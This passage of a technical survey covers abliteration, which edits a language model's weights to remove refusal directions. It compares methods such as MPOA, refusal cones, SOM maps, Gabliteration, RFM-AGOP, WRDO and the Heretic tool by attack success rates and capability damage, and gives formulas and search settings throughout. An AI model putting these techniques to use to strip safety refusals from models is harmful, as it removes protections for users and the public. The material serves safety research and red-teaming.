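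Plain abliteration had already produced nearly all of the gain in UGI, so the new method's main advantage is the higher NatInt score. Lai suggests that safety training had suppressed some of the model's reasoning, which other researchers call a "safety tax", and that removing refusal restored it. But plain abliteration made the model about as uncensored without raising its NatInt score. Lai's explanation therefore works only if damage from plain abliteration happened to cancel the gain almost exactly.

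These scores come from single runs on one model. The two edited versions also differ in how Lai obtained the refusal direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restoring row lengths.

Young's broader tests of MPOA, on ten models, don't show a general gain in reasoning. Each model's average change over five capability benchmarks ranged from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.4. Scores on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell in seven models and rose in three, mostly by less than a point. Young used Heretic's version of the method and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning mode, so this isn't a direct replication of Lai's result.

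With the same search budget and the same cap on first-token KL, MPOA left less refusal than the plain edit on all ten models, by 3 to 60 percentage points. The smallest differences could easily be noise, but the largest probably aren't. On six of the models, however, MPOA also lowered the probability of the original model's answers to harmless prompts by more than the plain edit did, so some of its advantage may come from making a bigger change. The rest could come from either projection or row restoration.

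### The leak in post-norm models

Everything so far assumes that a block adds its output directly to the residual stream. A post-norm model applies an RMSNorm to the output first. Of the models Young edited, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B do this.

If o is the output of the edited matrix, the stream receives γ ⊙ o / rms(o). Its component along r is

(γ ⊙ r)ᵀo / rms(o).

Ordinary ablation makes rᵀo zero, but this expression contains γ ⊙ r in place of r. γ ⊙ r and r point the same way only if the gains are equal wherever r is non-zero. Otherwise, some of the removed direction can leak back in through the normalisation.

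Suppose the gains are (1, 2), r is still (0.6, 0.8), and the matrix produces the output (1, 1). Without an edit, the normalised output has a component of 2.2 along r. Plain ablation changes the matrix's output to (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along r. Normalisation then scales this small vector up, and the gains double its second entry, which gives about (1.13, −1.70). The component along r is now −0.68, which is much smaller in magnitude than before but has the opposite sign.

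The leak should be worse where the gains are more uneven. Young counted the sets of post-norm gains in which at least one gain was more than 20 times its layer's median. The two Gemma models had 39 such sets out of 92 and 27 out of 120, while the two OLMo models had 3 and 1 out of 128 each.

Gemma 3 also has these normalisation steps, which weakens the connection between Lai's theory and his test. If an edit shrinks all of a block's output by the same factor, the normalisation reverses the change before the output reaches the residual stream. Only changes in the relative sizes of the entries could have caused the damage that Lai wanted to prevent.

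### Correcting the leak

Young's corrected edit removes the direction that becomes r after normalisation. With b = γ ⊙ r, it changes the matrix to

W′ = W − λ a bᵀW, where bᵀa = 1.

Multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = (1 − λ)bᵀW, so at λ = 1 the block no longer writes along r. This is an oblique projection, which measures the output along b but subtracts along a different vector, a. Ideally a is r with each entry divided by its gain, because the gains then turn a back into r. In the example, b is (0.6, 1.6) and a is (0.6, 0.4). The output (1, 1) becomes (−0.32, 0.12), and multiplying by the gains gives (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r.

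Many real gains are close to zero, and dividing by them would produce very large entries, so Young used a regularised division that limits the size of those entries. The corrected edit also restores row lengths only as far as it can without adding anything back along b, which avoids the leftover in Lai's procedure.

Young compared the corrected edit with MPOA on the four post-norm models, using the same held-out harmful prompts.

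| Model | Refusal after MPOA | Change with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2% | −4.2 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4% | −19.9 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6% | −3.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0% | −7.5 points |

All four changes go in the expected direction, but each comes from a single search. On two smaller Qwen models, repeating the searches with a different random seed changed refusal by a median of 9.4 points, which is larger than three of the four changes here. Olmo-3.1-32B still refused more than half of the prompts with the correction, so the leak can't be the main reason it keeps refusing after this kind of edit.

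Gemma-4-31B showed the largest improvement but also suffered severe damage. Its average capability score fell by 21.4 points, with drops of 53.0 points on HumanEval and 33.6 on MBPP, both tests of programming. It also lost about 10 points each in general knowledge and instruction following, while its maths score barely changed. OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average, again mostly in programming. On the other two models, no benchmark moved by more than eight points.

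Normalisation may have contributed to the damage. When an edit removes most of a block's output, dividing by rms(o) enlarges the rest. In the example, the part of the output perpendicular to r grows to about four times its original size. Young checked the corrected weights algebraically but did not measure the edited models' writes to the stream, so the cause is unknown. On Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-2-32B, the corrected edit also moved the model further from its original answers than MPOA did, and a stronger edit could explain both the lower refusal and the lost capability.

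## The view that refusal occupies several directions

Suppose harmful prompts about hacking differ from the harmless mean by (3, 1) and those about fraud by (3, −1). With equal numbers of each, the difference-in-means is (3, 0), so plain abliteration removes the first axis. The hacking prompts still differ from the harmless mean by (0, 1) and the fraud prompts by (0, −1). If later layers can trigger refusal from these differences, the edited model will keep refusing both kinds of request.

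Recalculating the difference-in-means after the edit wouldn't help, because the two remainders average to zero. Cleaning the direction or restoring row lengths wouldn't help either, since the editor would still be targeting only one direction. The second axis has to go too. If the directions to remove are perpendicular and have length one, the editor can put them in the columns of a matrix V and use

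W ← W − V VᵀW,

which is ordinary full-strength abliteration with several directions in place of one. The difficult part is finding the right directions.

### Learning a direction by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They first define two properties a refusal direction should have. Adding more of it should make the model more likely to refuse (monotonic scaling), and ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse without changing its behaviour on harmless ones (surgical ablation).

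They turn these two properties into three losses, which are numbers that fall as the direction r gets better:

- The ablation loss is low when the model, with r ablated, gives a high probability to a compliant answer to a harmful prompt.
- The addition loss is low when the model, with r added at one layer, gives a high probability to refusing a harmless prompt.
- The retain loss is the KL divergence between the original and ablated models on harmless prompts. It covers about 30 tokens of the answer, so it is a stricter check than first-token KL.

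The total is a weighted sum,

L = λ_abl L_abl + λ_add L_add + λ_ret L_ret.

Refusal direction optimisation (RDO) starts with a random r and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce L, keeping the model's weights fixed and rescaling r to length one after each step. The target answers and refusals come from the same model, steered with its difference-in-means direction, so this form of RDO works only if plain ablation succeeds at least sometimes.

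Wollschläger and colleagues tested RDO on seven chat models. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, ablating the RDO direction gave an attack success rate within 2.3 percentage points of the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction on every model. RDO's clearer advantage was that it had smaller side effects, especially on TruthfulQA.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unedited | Difference-in-means ablated | RDO ablated |
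|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The loss was about 40% smaller on average with RDO. This result is still only about single directions. It shows that removing a different direction can do less damage than removing the difference-in-means direction, which people who want to clean the difference-in-means direction would also expect.

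### Refusal cones

To look for more than one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues search for a whole region in which every direction has both refusal properties. They take N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length one and consider every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

This set is a refusal cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of the plane between them. The λs can't be negative because adding −b₁, for example, would push the model away from refusal.

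At each step, the optimiser draws random directions from the cone and averages the three losses over them. It also adds the average loss on the basis vectors, which lie at the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. After adjusting the basis, it makes the vectors perpendicular again by removing each vector's overlap with the earlier ones.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models have longer residual-stream vectors, which may leave room for more perpendicular directions that affect refusal.

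A cone differs from the hacking and fraud example, where the editor has to remove two directions to stop refusal. Removing any one direction in a cone should be enough.

A cone of refusal directions can exist even if refusal depends on just one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 4, so that only the position along (1, 1) matters. A harmful prompt at (3, 3) has a total of 6, so the model refuses it. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 3) and ablating the second leaves (3, 0). Both have a total of 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 units along either axis to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Every direction between the two axes also works for both ablation and addition, so together these directions form a two-dimensional cone around (1, 1).

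Finding a cone therefore doesn't show that its directions do different things. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether they do on Gemma 2 2B by drawing several directions from its four-dimensional cone and keeping the most successful one for each prompt. They compared this with sampling the same number of answers using the single RDO direction. The cone did better with few attempts, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts. With many attempts, the randomness of the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

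### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Perpendicular directions don't affect each other at the moment of ablation. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation x leaves the amount of r unchanged:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx.

The next layer can break this separation. Suppose an activation has 2 units of v and none of r, and the next layer adds one unit of r for each unit of v. The stream then has 2 units of each. If an editor ablates v before that layer, the layer adds no r, so ablating v also removes r even though the two directions are perpendicular.

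Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They used RDO to find a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each while tracking the other through the network. Ablating either one reduced the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v are independent if, at every layer considered,

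cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v), and cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r).

Here "x with r ablated" is the activation when r has been removed from the start, so the comparison includes the effects of earlier layers. The search for independent directions adds a fourth loss that penalises the squared change in each cosine. Each new direction must be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the independent directions found before it.

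This produced several directions that each suppressed refusal much better than a random vector did, although later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded the rate for difference-in-means once four or more were removed. Further directions added progressively less. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't improve on removing one.

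This is the best evidence in the paper that several directions contribute to refusal, because the gains are cumulative. But it took four independent directions to beat one difference-in-means direction, which suggests that this single direction already captures much of what the others do. The comparison with other layers is less informative than it looks, because mean directions from different layers may well resemble one another, in which case removing several would remove little more than removing one. The test of joint removal also covers only one small model.

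The number of such directions may depend on how a developer trains the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RDO as part of a defence that repeatedly finds a refusal direction and trains the model to refuse without it, so that the model has several directions that can each cause refusal. If the training succeeds, removing one direction would leave another that still works, as in the hacking and fraud example.

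### Covering the harmful prompts with a map

RDO requires gradients through the whole language model, which makes it slow. Other methods look for the directions in stored activations.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, assume that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, which several closely related directions describe better than one. They cover the harmful activations with a self-organising map, a grid of points that spreads out to fit a cloud of data. At each step, the algorithm picks a harmful activation x at random and moves every point wᵢ towards it:

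wᵢ ← wᵢ + α θᵢ(x − wᵢ).

The factor θᵢ is largest for the point nearest to x and smaller for points further from it on the grid, so neighbouring points end up covering neighbouring parts of the cloud. Subtracting the harmless mean from each point gives one candidate direction per point.

Piras and colleagues prove that this method generalises difference-in-means. If the map has only one point, each step moves that point part of the way to the latest activation, so it approaches the harmful mean. If the step size is 1/t at step t, the point is exactly at the mean after one pass through the data. For example, the values 2, 4 and 9 move a point that starts at zero to 2, then 3, then 5, which is the average of the three values. With two points, a map of the hacking and fraud prompts could settle near (3, 1) and (3, −1), and so recover both directions.

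In the experiments, the map had 16 points. A search then selected two to seven of the candidate directions, guided by a judge model that labelled the answers as harmful or not. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The RDO column shows results from ablating the single most effective RDO direction.

| Model | Difference-in-means | RDO | Two to seven map directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
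| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with a defence | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

Using more directions usually helped, but how much depended on the model. Llama 2 rose from 7.5% with two directions to 59.1% with seven, while Llama 3 had already reached 82.4% with two. The defended Mistral model peaked at five directions and did worse with seven.

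The largest gains may partly reflect weak baselines. With difference-in-means, Wollschläger and colleagues got success rates of about 80% on Llama 3 8B and 79% on Gemma 2 9B, while Piras and colleagues got 15% and 39%. The two groups used different harmful requests and judges, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such large gaps. Piras and colleagues also ran hundreds of search trials for their own method but used a simple rule to choose the layer for difference-in-means, so some of the improvement could come from the more extensive search.

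The map directions were often moderately or strongly aligned with one another. Piras and colleagues take this as evidence against requiring directions to be perpendicular, as the refusal-cone method does, because that requirement might discard useful ones. The objection is reasonable when an editor ablates directions one at a time, but it matters much less when the editor removes them all together. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) span the same plane as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so removing either pair completely has the same effect.

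Aligned directions cause a problem if the editor removes them one after another, as Piras and colleagues do. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing (3, 1) from the fraud activation (3, −1) leaves (0.6, −1.8), and then removing (3, −1) leaves (−0.48, −1.44). The result is almost half as long as the original activation and again has a component along (3, 1). Piras and colleagues repeat the removals after every layer, which shrinks the remainder each time, so a single pass would leave much more than their method does.

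### Taking the largest differences

A more direct approach is to look for the directions in which harmful and harmless activations differ most. *Gabliteration* (Gülmez, 2025) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracts their activations and makes each difference a row of a matrix D. It then computes the singular vectors of D. The first is the direction that accounts for the most squared length across the rows, and the second accounts for the most of what remains.

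If the rows are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first singular vector is (1, 0), the same direction that difference-in-means gives. The second is (0, 1), a direction in which the mean has no component. The first accounts for 18 of the 20 units of the rows' total squared length, and the second for the other 2.

The decomposition ranks directions only by the size of the differences they capture, so Gülmez is assuming that the leading ones describe refusal. A large difference may have nothing to do with refusal. If the harmless prompts vary widely in subject, random pairing carries that variation into D, and a direction for subject could then rank second, ahead of the rest of the refusal signal.

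With the top k singular vectors in the columns of R, the edit subtracts a fraction α of PW from the weights, where

P = R(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀ.

Gülmez writes the multiplication in the opposite order. The λ is there for numerical stability. But singular vectors from one decomposition are perpendicular and have length one, so RᵀR is the identity matrix, P equals RRᵀ/(1 + λ), and λ only weakens the edit. With his default settings, the edit removes less than half of the component along these directions at any one layer.

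Gülmez compared this method with mean-difference abliteration in Heretic on ten models of up to about 7 billion parameters. His method averaged a 5.6% refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts and a KL divergence of about 0.09, compared with 10.9% and about 0.18 for Heretic. His method had the lower refusal rate on eight models and the lower divergence on eight, though not the same eight.

These averages favour Gabliteration, but they don't show that the extra direction was responsible. The two methods also choose layers and strengths differently, and Gülmez doesn't report a version that changes only the number of directions. He counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and several of the differences are only a few prompts out of 100.

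Training may also determine whether a second singular vector matters. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measures the spread of refusal with stable rank, the total squared length divided by the squared length along the first singular vector. In the hacking and fraud example it is 20/18, or about 1.1, so one direction dominates. The paper reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank and make single-direction ablation less effective. When the stable rank is low, the mean direction and the first singular vector are almost the same.

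### Following a classifier's gradients

Directions can also come from a classifier that separates harmful activations from harmless ones. A linear classifier gives only one direction, because its output changes fastest in the same direction at every point, but a classifier with a curved boundary can give several. This is the idea behind the recursive feature machine that Winninger uses in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*.

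The algorithm fits a classifier f that compares activations using a matrix M, which sets how much each direction counts towards their distance. It then computes the gradient of f at each activation and replaces M with the average

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Directions in which the classifier changes quickly now get more weight, and the process repeats. Winninger also mixes each new M with the old one to keep the algorithm stable. The eigenvectors of the final M are the candidate refusal directions, ranked by their eigenvalues μᵢ.

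Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.5) near the hacking prompts and (1, −0.5) near the fraud prompts. With equal numbers of each, the average has an eigenvalue of 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Winninger removes each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue:

W ← W − Σ (μᵢ/μ₁) vᵢvᵢᵀW.

The edit would remove all of the first axis but only a quarter of the second, which should limit the damage from ablating less important directions.

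Winninger built the training set from harmful prompts and harmless counterparts on similar subjects, in four languages. The new results are for three Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The "topic clusters" method groups harmful prompts by subject and calculates a separate mean difference for each group.

| Attack success rate | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
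| Difference-in-means | 51% | 7% | 6% |
| Refusal cone, five directions | 56% | 34% | not tested |
| Topic clusters, five directions | 91% | 37% | 12% |
| Recursive feature machine, one direction | 52% | 20% | 6% |
| Recursive feature machine, three directions | 83% | 62% | 17% |
| Recursive feature machine, five directions | 92% | 73% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that larger models store refusal in more dimensions. The 8B results fit this conclusion well, but five directions barely worked on the 14B model. Its refusal could occupy many more directions, or the method could be finding the wrong ones. The comparison with cones may also be unfair, because Winninger optimised the cones with the reasoning mode switched off.

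The extra directions also failed the addition test. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the output unreadable, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. The later ones are not refusal directions by Wollschläger and colleagues' definition. They may represent something that refusal depends on, such as recognising that a request is harmful, since the classifier learns to separate prompts by whether they are harmful rather than by whether the model refuses them.

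### One direction with unequal weights

The mean could also be a poor direction because it gives every harmful prompt the same weight. Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026), in *WRDO*, calculate a separate direction rᵢ for each of 128 harmful prompts by subtracting the harmless mean from the prompt's activation and scaling the result to length one. They then combine these directions using learned weights:

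r = Σ wᵢrᵢ, scaled to length one.

In the hacking and fraud example, equal weights give (1, 0), while weights of 1 and −1 give (0, 1). Learned weights can therefore produce any direction in the plane, but only one at each layer, so the edit to each matrix still has rank one, as in plain abliteration.

Evseev and colleagues learn the weights in two ways. The first is an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of weights and moves towards those that lead to more harmful answers. The second uses reinforcement learning and also penalises KL divergence on harmless prompts. The table gives attack success rates at the lowest edit strength they tested, except for RDO and Heretic, which set the strength automatically.

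| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 22% | 41% | 40% |
| RDO | 34% | 61% | 40% |
| Heretic | 77% | 76% | 62% |
| Equal weights | 8% | 64% | 49% |
| Evolutionary search | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 82% | 92% |

The equal-weights row shows that separate directions for each prompt aren't enough, and that the learned weights produce most of the gain. Two of the three models are base models, which haven't had the usual chat training, so a low success rate in them may not always mean that they refuse.

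At a higher edit strength, the reinforcement-learning version had success rates of 93%, 92% and 93% on the same three models, compared with 95%, 87% and 85% for refusal cones. Evseev and colleagues conclude that their improvement comes from weighting the prompts, not from removing more dimensions. These results are good evidence that a well-chosen single direction can compete with a cone, although each cone result comes from one run.

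In their experiments on the chat version of Qwen3 8B, Heretic's single-direction edit had a HarmBench success rate of 87%, higher than Winninger's 73% with five directions. The two papers used different judges and response lengths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, poor settings may explain part of the failure that Winninger attributes to using one direction.

Optimising against one judge risks finding a direction that scores well with that judge without producing answers that another judge classifies as harmful. When Evseev and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the edited model scored 84% with Qwen3Guard and 0% with WildGuard. Weights learned with WildGuard transferred better and also did well on a HarmBench classifier not used in the search.

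### The cost of removing more

Young notes that each direction an editor removes also takes away some of the model's capacity. Suppose two harmless prompts in the hacking and fraud example differ from the harmless mean by (0, 2) and (0, −2). Plain abliteration leaves both unchanged. Removing the second axis moves both to (0, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

Gülmez gives an upper bound on this kind of damage. Leaving out a factor close to one, the change to the part of a weight matrix W that a task uses is at most

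α‖W‖ cos θ,

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the matrix and θ is the smallest angle between any direction being removed and any direction the task uses. Adding another direction can make that angle smaller but never larger, so the bound can only stay the same or get worse.

In his experiments, removing the chosen directions completely often caused repetition and incoherent text, while partial removal kept the output fluent. He doesn't report how often this happened. He also warns that taking more singular vectors may include directions the model needs for other tasks.

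When Piras and colleagues ablated seven directions in Llama 2 7B, the average distance of harmful prompts from their own mean fell from 5.85 to 1.25. They interpret this as the removal of variation connected with refusal. But some of the lost variation may have carried information about the specific request in each prompt.

Removing more directions doesn't always reduce a model's measured capability. When Winninger removed several from Qwen3 8B, it kept its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen3 14B lost accuracy, and Winninger couldn't explain why.

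Removing a single direction can also severely damage a model. Evseev and colleagues varied the penalty on KL divergence while learning weights for Qwen3-8B-Base. With the weakest penalty, the attack success rate was 95%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84% to 38%. With a stronger penalty, accuracy was 83% and the success rate was still 91%. Each edit removed one direction per layer, so the damage depended heavily on which direction was removed.

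An editor therefore has reason to remove extra directions only if doing so stops refusals that removing a better single direction would not. This benefit is less certain because Joad and colleagues found that different types of refusal share a large common component.

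## The view that an automated search should choose the edit

In several results that seem to favour extra directions, the winning method also had better-tuned settings, which weakens the comparison. Piras and colleagues, for example, searched far more extensively for good settings for their own method than for their baseline.

Some developers think the main lesson is that a computer should try many versions of the edit, measure each one and keep the best. The theory of refusal directions doesn't predict which layer will supply the best direction, or how strongly to edit each layer. Edits using Petrov's six successful layers did very different amounts of damage, and only measurement could show which did the least.

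### What Heretic adjusts

Heretic, which Weidmann released in 2025, chooses the edit automatically. The edit itself comes from earlier work. In *Fully automatic censorship removal for language models*, Weidmann (2025) credits the paper by Arditi and colleagues, Lai's projected abliteration, and an article by Maxime Labonne, who publishes abliterated models.

For each layer, Heretic computes a difference-in-means just before the model writes the first token of its answer. Leaving aside projection and the restoring of row lengths, it then makes the usual edit, except that the strength can vary by layer. Weidmann, under the username p-e-w, describes how the tool sets these strengths in the *Heretic* documentation.

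A model with 20 layers has 40 matrices to edit, and choosing a separate strength for each would make the search very slow. Heretic instead describes the strengths with a profile defined by four numbers: the highest strength, the layer where it occurs, the lowest strength, and how far from the peak the lowest strength occurs. For example, if the strength falls in a straight line from a peak of 1.0 in layer 12 to a minimum of 0.2 four layers away, layers 11 and 13 get 0.8, and layers 10 and 14 get 0.6. Because the profile has only one peak, it can't edit two distant groups of layers strongly while sparing the layers between them.

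Attention and MLP blocks each get their own profile, so the search can edit the MLP blocks more gently. Weidmann found that editing MLP blocks tends to do more damage than editing attention, though he gives no measurements.

The search also chooses the direction. It can give each layer its own direction or use one direction everywhere, and that one direction can be a mix of two neighbouring layers' directions. For example, if layer 10's direction is (1, 0) and layer 11's is (0, 1), a setting of 10.25 gives (0.75, 0.25), or about (0.95, 0.32) after scaling to length one. The mixed directions all lie on a single path that runs from each layer's direction to the next. Weidmann calls them a "vast space of additional directions", but the search still can't reach most of the directions that RDO could learn. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, mixing them adds very little.

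According to Young, version 2.0 of Heretic made ARA its default method. ARA fits outputs instead of removing a direction. The direction-based edit is still available. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported Weidmann's death (*В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ*).

### The two scores

Heretic searches for an edit that minimises both the share of answers to harmful prompts that contain a stock refusal phrase and the first-token KL divergence on harmless prompts. The version that Young tested looked for 33 phrases in the first 100 tokens of each answer. Neither score measures what an editor wants very reliably, but both take little compute, which matters because the search has to calculate them for every trial.

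Weidmann's main evidence for the approach is a comparison on Gemma 3 12B. The unedited model refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts, while Heretic's version and two versions by other people each refused three. The KL divergence was 0.16 for Heretic's version and 0.45 and 1.04 for the others. Labonne's version, at 1.04, already used different strengths in different layers, so varying the strength isn't enough by itself.

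This comparison favours Heretic, because its search minimised the same two measures that the comparison used. The other editors may have aimed for something else, such as answers that read well. The result shows that a search can find an edit with much lower divergence at the same refusal count, but it's weaker evidence that Heretic's version is the better model.

### How the search chooses settings

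The two profiles and the choice of direction give nine settings. Trying every combination of just five values per setting would take almost two million trials, and the tool has to edit the model and generate a full set of answers in each one. Gradient descent doesn't directly apply either, because a count of phrases changes in whole numbers, not smoothly.

Heretic uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. It begins with random settings. It then splits the finished trials into a good group and a poor group, and models each group separately. If l(s) is how densely the good trials cluster around settings s, and g(s) is the same for the poor trials, the estimator generates candidates that resemble the good trials and picks the one with the highest value of

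l(s) / g(s).

Suppose the search has finished 20 trials, five good and 15 poor. Four of the good trials (80%) and three of the poor ones (20%) had a peak strength near 0.9, so the ratio of good to poor percentages is 4. Near a strength of 1.5 there was one good trial (20%) and six poor ones (40%), a ratio of 0.5. The next trial will therefore probably use a strength near 0.9. Its result then joins one of the groups, and the process repeats.

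A real Parzen estimator uses smooth curves instead of these rough bands, placing a small bump at each past trial and adding the bumps together. "Tree-structured" means that some settings matter only for certain choices of another setting. For example, the layer that supplies a shared direction is irrelevant if every layer uses its own.

In Young's experiments, each search ran for 100 trials, the first 30 of them random. The estimator modelled the settings jointly, so it could learn, for example, that a strong attention edit works well only alongside a weak MLP edit. Within 75 trials, 34 of the 42 main searches had found a trial with as few refusals as the one eventually selected. This suggests that a few more trials would have made little difference, though a search can also get stuck among mediocre settings.

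The outcome depends heavily on the random seed. When Young repeated the searches on the two small Qwen models with a different seed, the refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by as much as 25.2 percentage points.

The guided trials may not always help. Young's main searches all used the same seed, so searches over the same settings began with the same 30 random trials. In two cases, searches on different models selected exactly the same settings, which would be very unlikely unless those settings came from the shared random trials. If they did, the 70 guided trials in those searches did not improve on the random ones.

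### Settings can't replace the choice of method

Young's results show that the form of the edit still matters after a search has tuned it. Young tuned the plain difference-in-means edit and MPOA with the same search over directions, strengths and profiles, and with the same number of trials. Qwen2.5-32B still refused 47.4% of held-out harmful prompts after the selected plain edit, compared with 3.9% after the selected MPOA edit. Young repeated the searches on two small models, where the choice of method accounted for 94% and 88% of the variance in refusal.

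These figures compare methods that a search had already tuned, so they don't show how much tuning contributes. Tuning could improve results more than changing the method does. But a search can only choose among the edits that its designer allows. In post-norm models, for example, the plain edit doesn't account for the normalization gains that follow it, whatever its strength. Young had to derive the corrected edit algebraically before a search could tune it.

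### Choosing one trial from many

A search with two scores usually has no single best trial. Suppose it produces these four:

| Trial | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.02 |
| B | 12 | 0.08 |
| C | 5 | 0.15 |
| D | 15 | 0.12 |

B has fewer refusals and a lower divergence than D, so there's no reason to choose D. None of the remaining three trials beats another on both scores. They form the Pareto front, the set of trials that can't be improved on one score without doing worse on the other. The search also uses this kind of comparison to sort its trials into good and poor, since it can't rank them by a single number.

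The editor still has to pick a point on the front. One way is to cap the KL divergence and take the point with the fewest refusals. A cap of 0.05 gives A, 0.1 gives B, and 0.2 gives C. The editor could also cap the number of refusals and take the point with the lowest divergence. A cap of 15 refusals gives B, and a cap of 10 gives C.

Young used different rules to choose the edit in two studies. In the earlier one, which compared four tools, Young ran Heretic for 50 trials per model and minimised KL divergence subject to a limit on refusals. In the later one, Young capped the divergence at 0.1 and chose the edit with the fewest refusals. A low divergence for Heretic in the first study therefore partly reflects the selection rule, and one can't compare its refusal counts directly with those in the second.

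The cap can even decide which tool looks better. Suppose a second tool produces trials at (20, 0.03), (14, 0.09) and (2, 0.18), and a comparison takes each tool's fewest refusals under the cap:

| Cap on KL | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 |

The second tool wins under the strict and loose caps but loses under the middle one. A paper that reported only the middle row would mislead readers, even if its numbers were correct.

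Similarly, the cap of 0.1 in Young's searches held back some methods more than others. In all eight of the main ARA searches, some trial above the cap had fewer refusals than the selected one, compared with only 15 of the 24 direction-based searches. Young also asked whether ARA loses less of its effect on newer models than direction-based edits do. In three of the four main pairs of models, the answer reversed when the cap changed. These reversals come from phrase counts on the search's own prompts, because Young tested only the selected models on new prompts. They are still a good reason to publish the whole front, as Young did, rather than one point on it.

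Edits published by other people suggest that the cap also limits how much refusal the search can remove. Young tested eight public edits of the same models, and four refused less than the best model from the controlled searches. On Qwen3.8-27B, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the public edit and 14.0% for the best model from the searches. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%. The four public edits had moved further from the original models, as measured by the average loss of log-probability per token on the original's own harmless answers, but their average capability scores changed by less than about one point. If these edits exceeded the 0.1 cap, an editor who followed it would have rejected them even though they removed much more refusal with little change in capability.

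### How a search exploits weak measures

People who tune a model by hand usually read some of its answers. An automated search uses only the two scores, so it will keep any edit that improves them, whatever else the edit does. Trying more settings makes this problem worse because it raises the chance of finding an edit that scores well for the wrong reason.

An edit can lower the phrase count just by changing how the model refuses. A model counts as having answered if it declines only after the first 100 tokens, declines in unusual words, or produces nonsense. The KL score gives some protection against nonsense, because an edit that makes the model incoherent will usually change its answers to harmless prompts too. In Young's main experiments, broken responses made up at most 0.6% of any edited model's answers, so the search didn't often lower the count this way.

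First-token KL has a different weakness. It stays low if an edit leaves the first word of harmless answers alone but damages everything after it. The search's corrected edit for Gemma-4-31B badly damaged the model even though it passed the 0.1 cap, which was meant to prevent such damage.

A search can also overfit the prompts it uses to compare settings. Suppose many settings would each leave the model refusing about 10% of harmful prompts in the long run. On a sample of 100 prompts, chance alone moves the number of refusals by about three in either direction. The search picks the setting with the lowest count, perhaps five or six, but that count is low mostly by luck, so the editor sees more refusals on new prompts.

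Young measured how much this matters by comparing phrase counts on the search prompts with a refusal judge's labels on the held-out ones. Across the 42 main edited models, the two had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The search's score therefore helps show which edits removed more refusal, but it was much less reliable for finer comparisons. In some cases, a newer model appeared to keep more refusal than its predecessor on the search prompts but less on the held-out ones.

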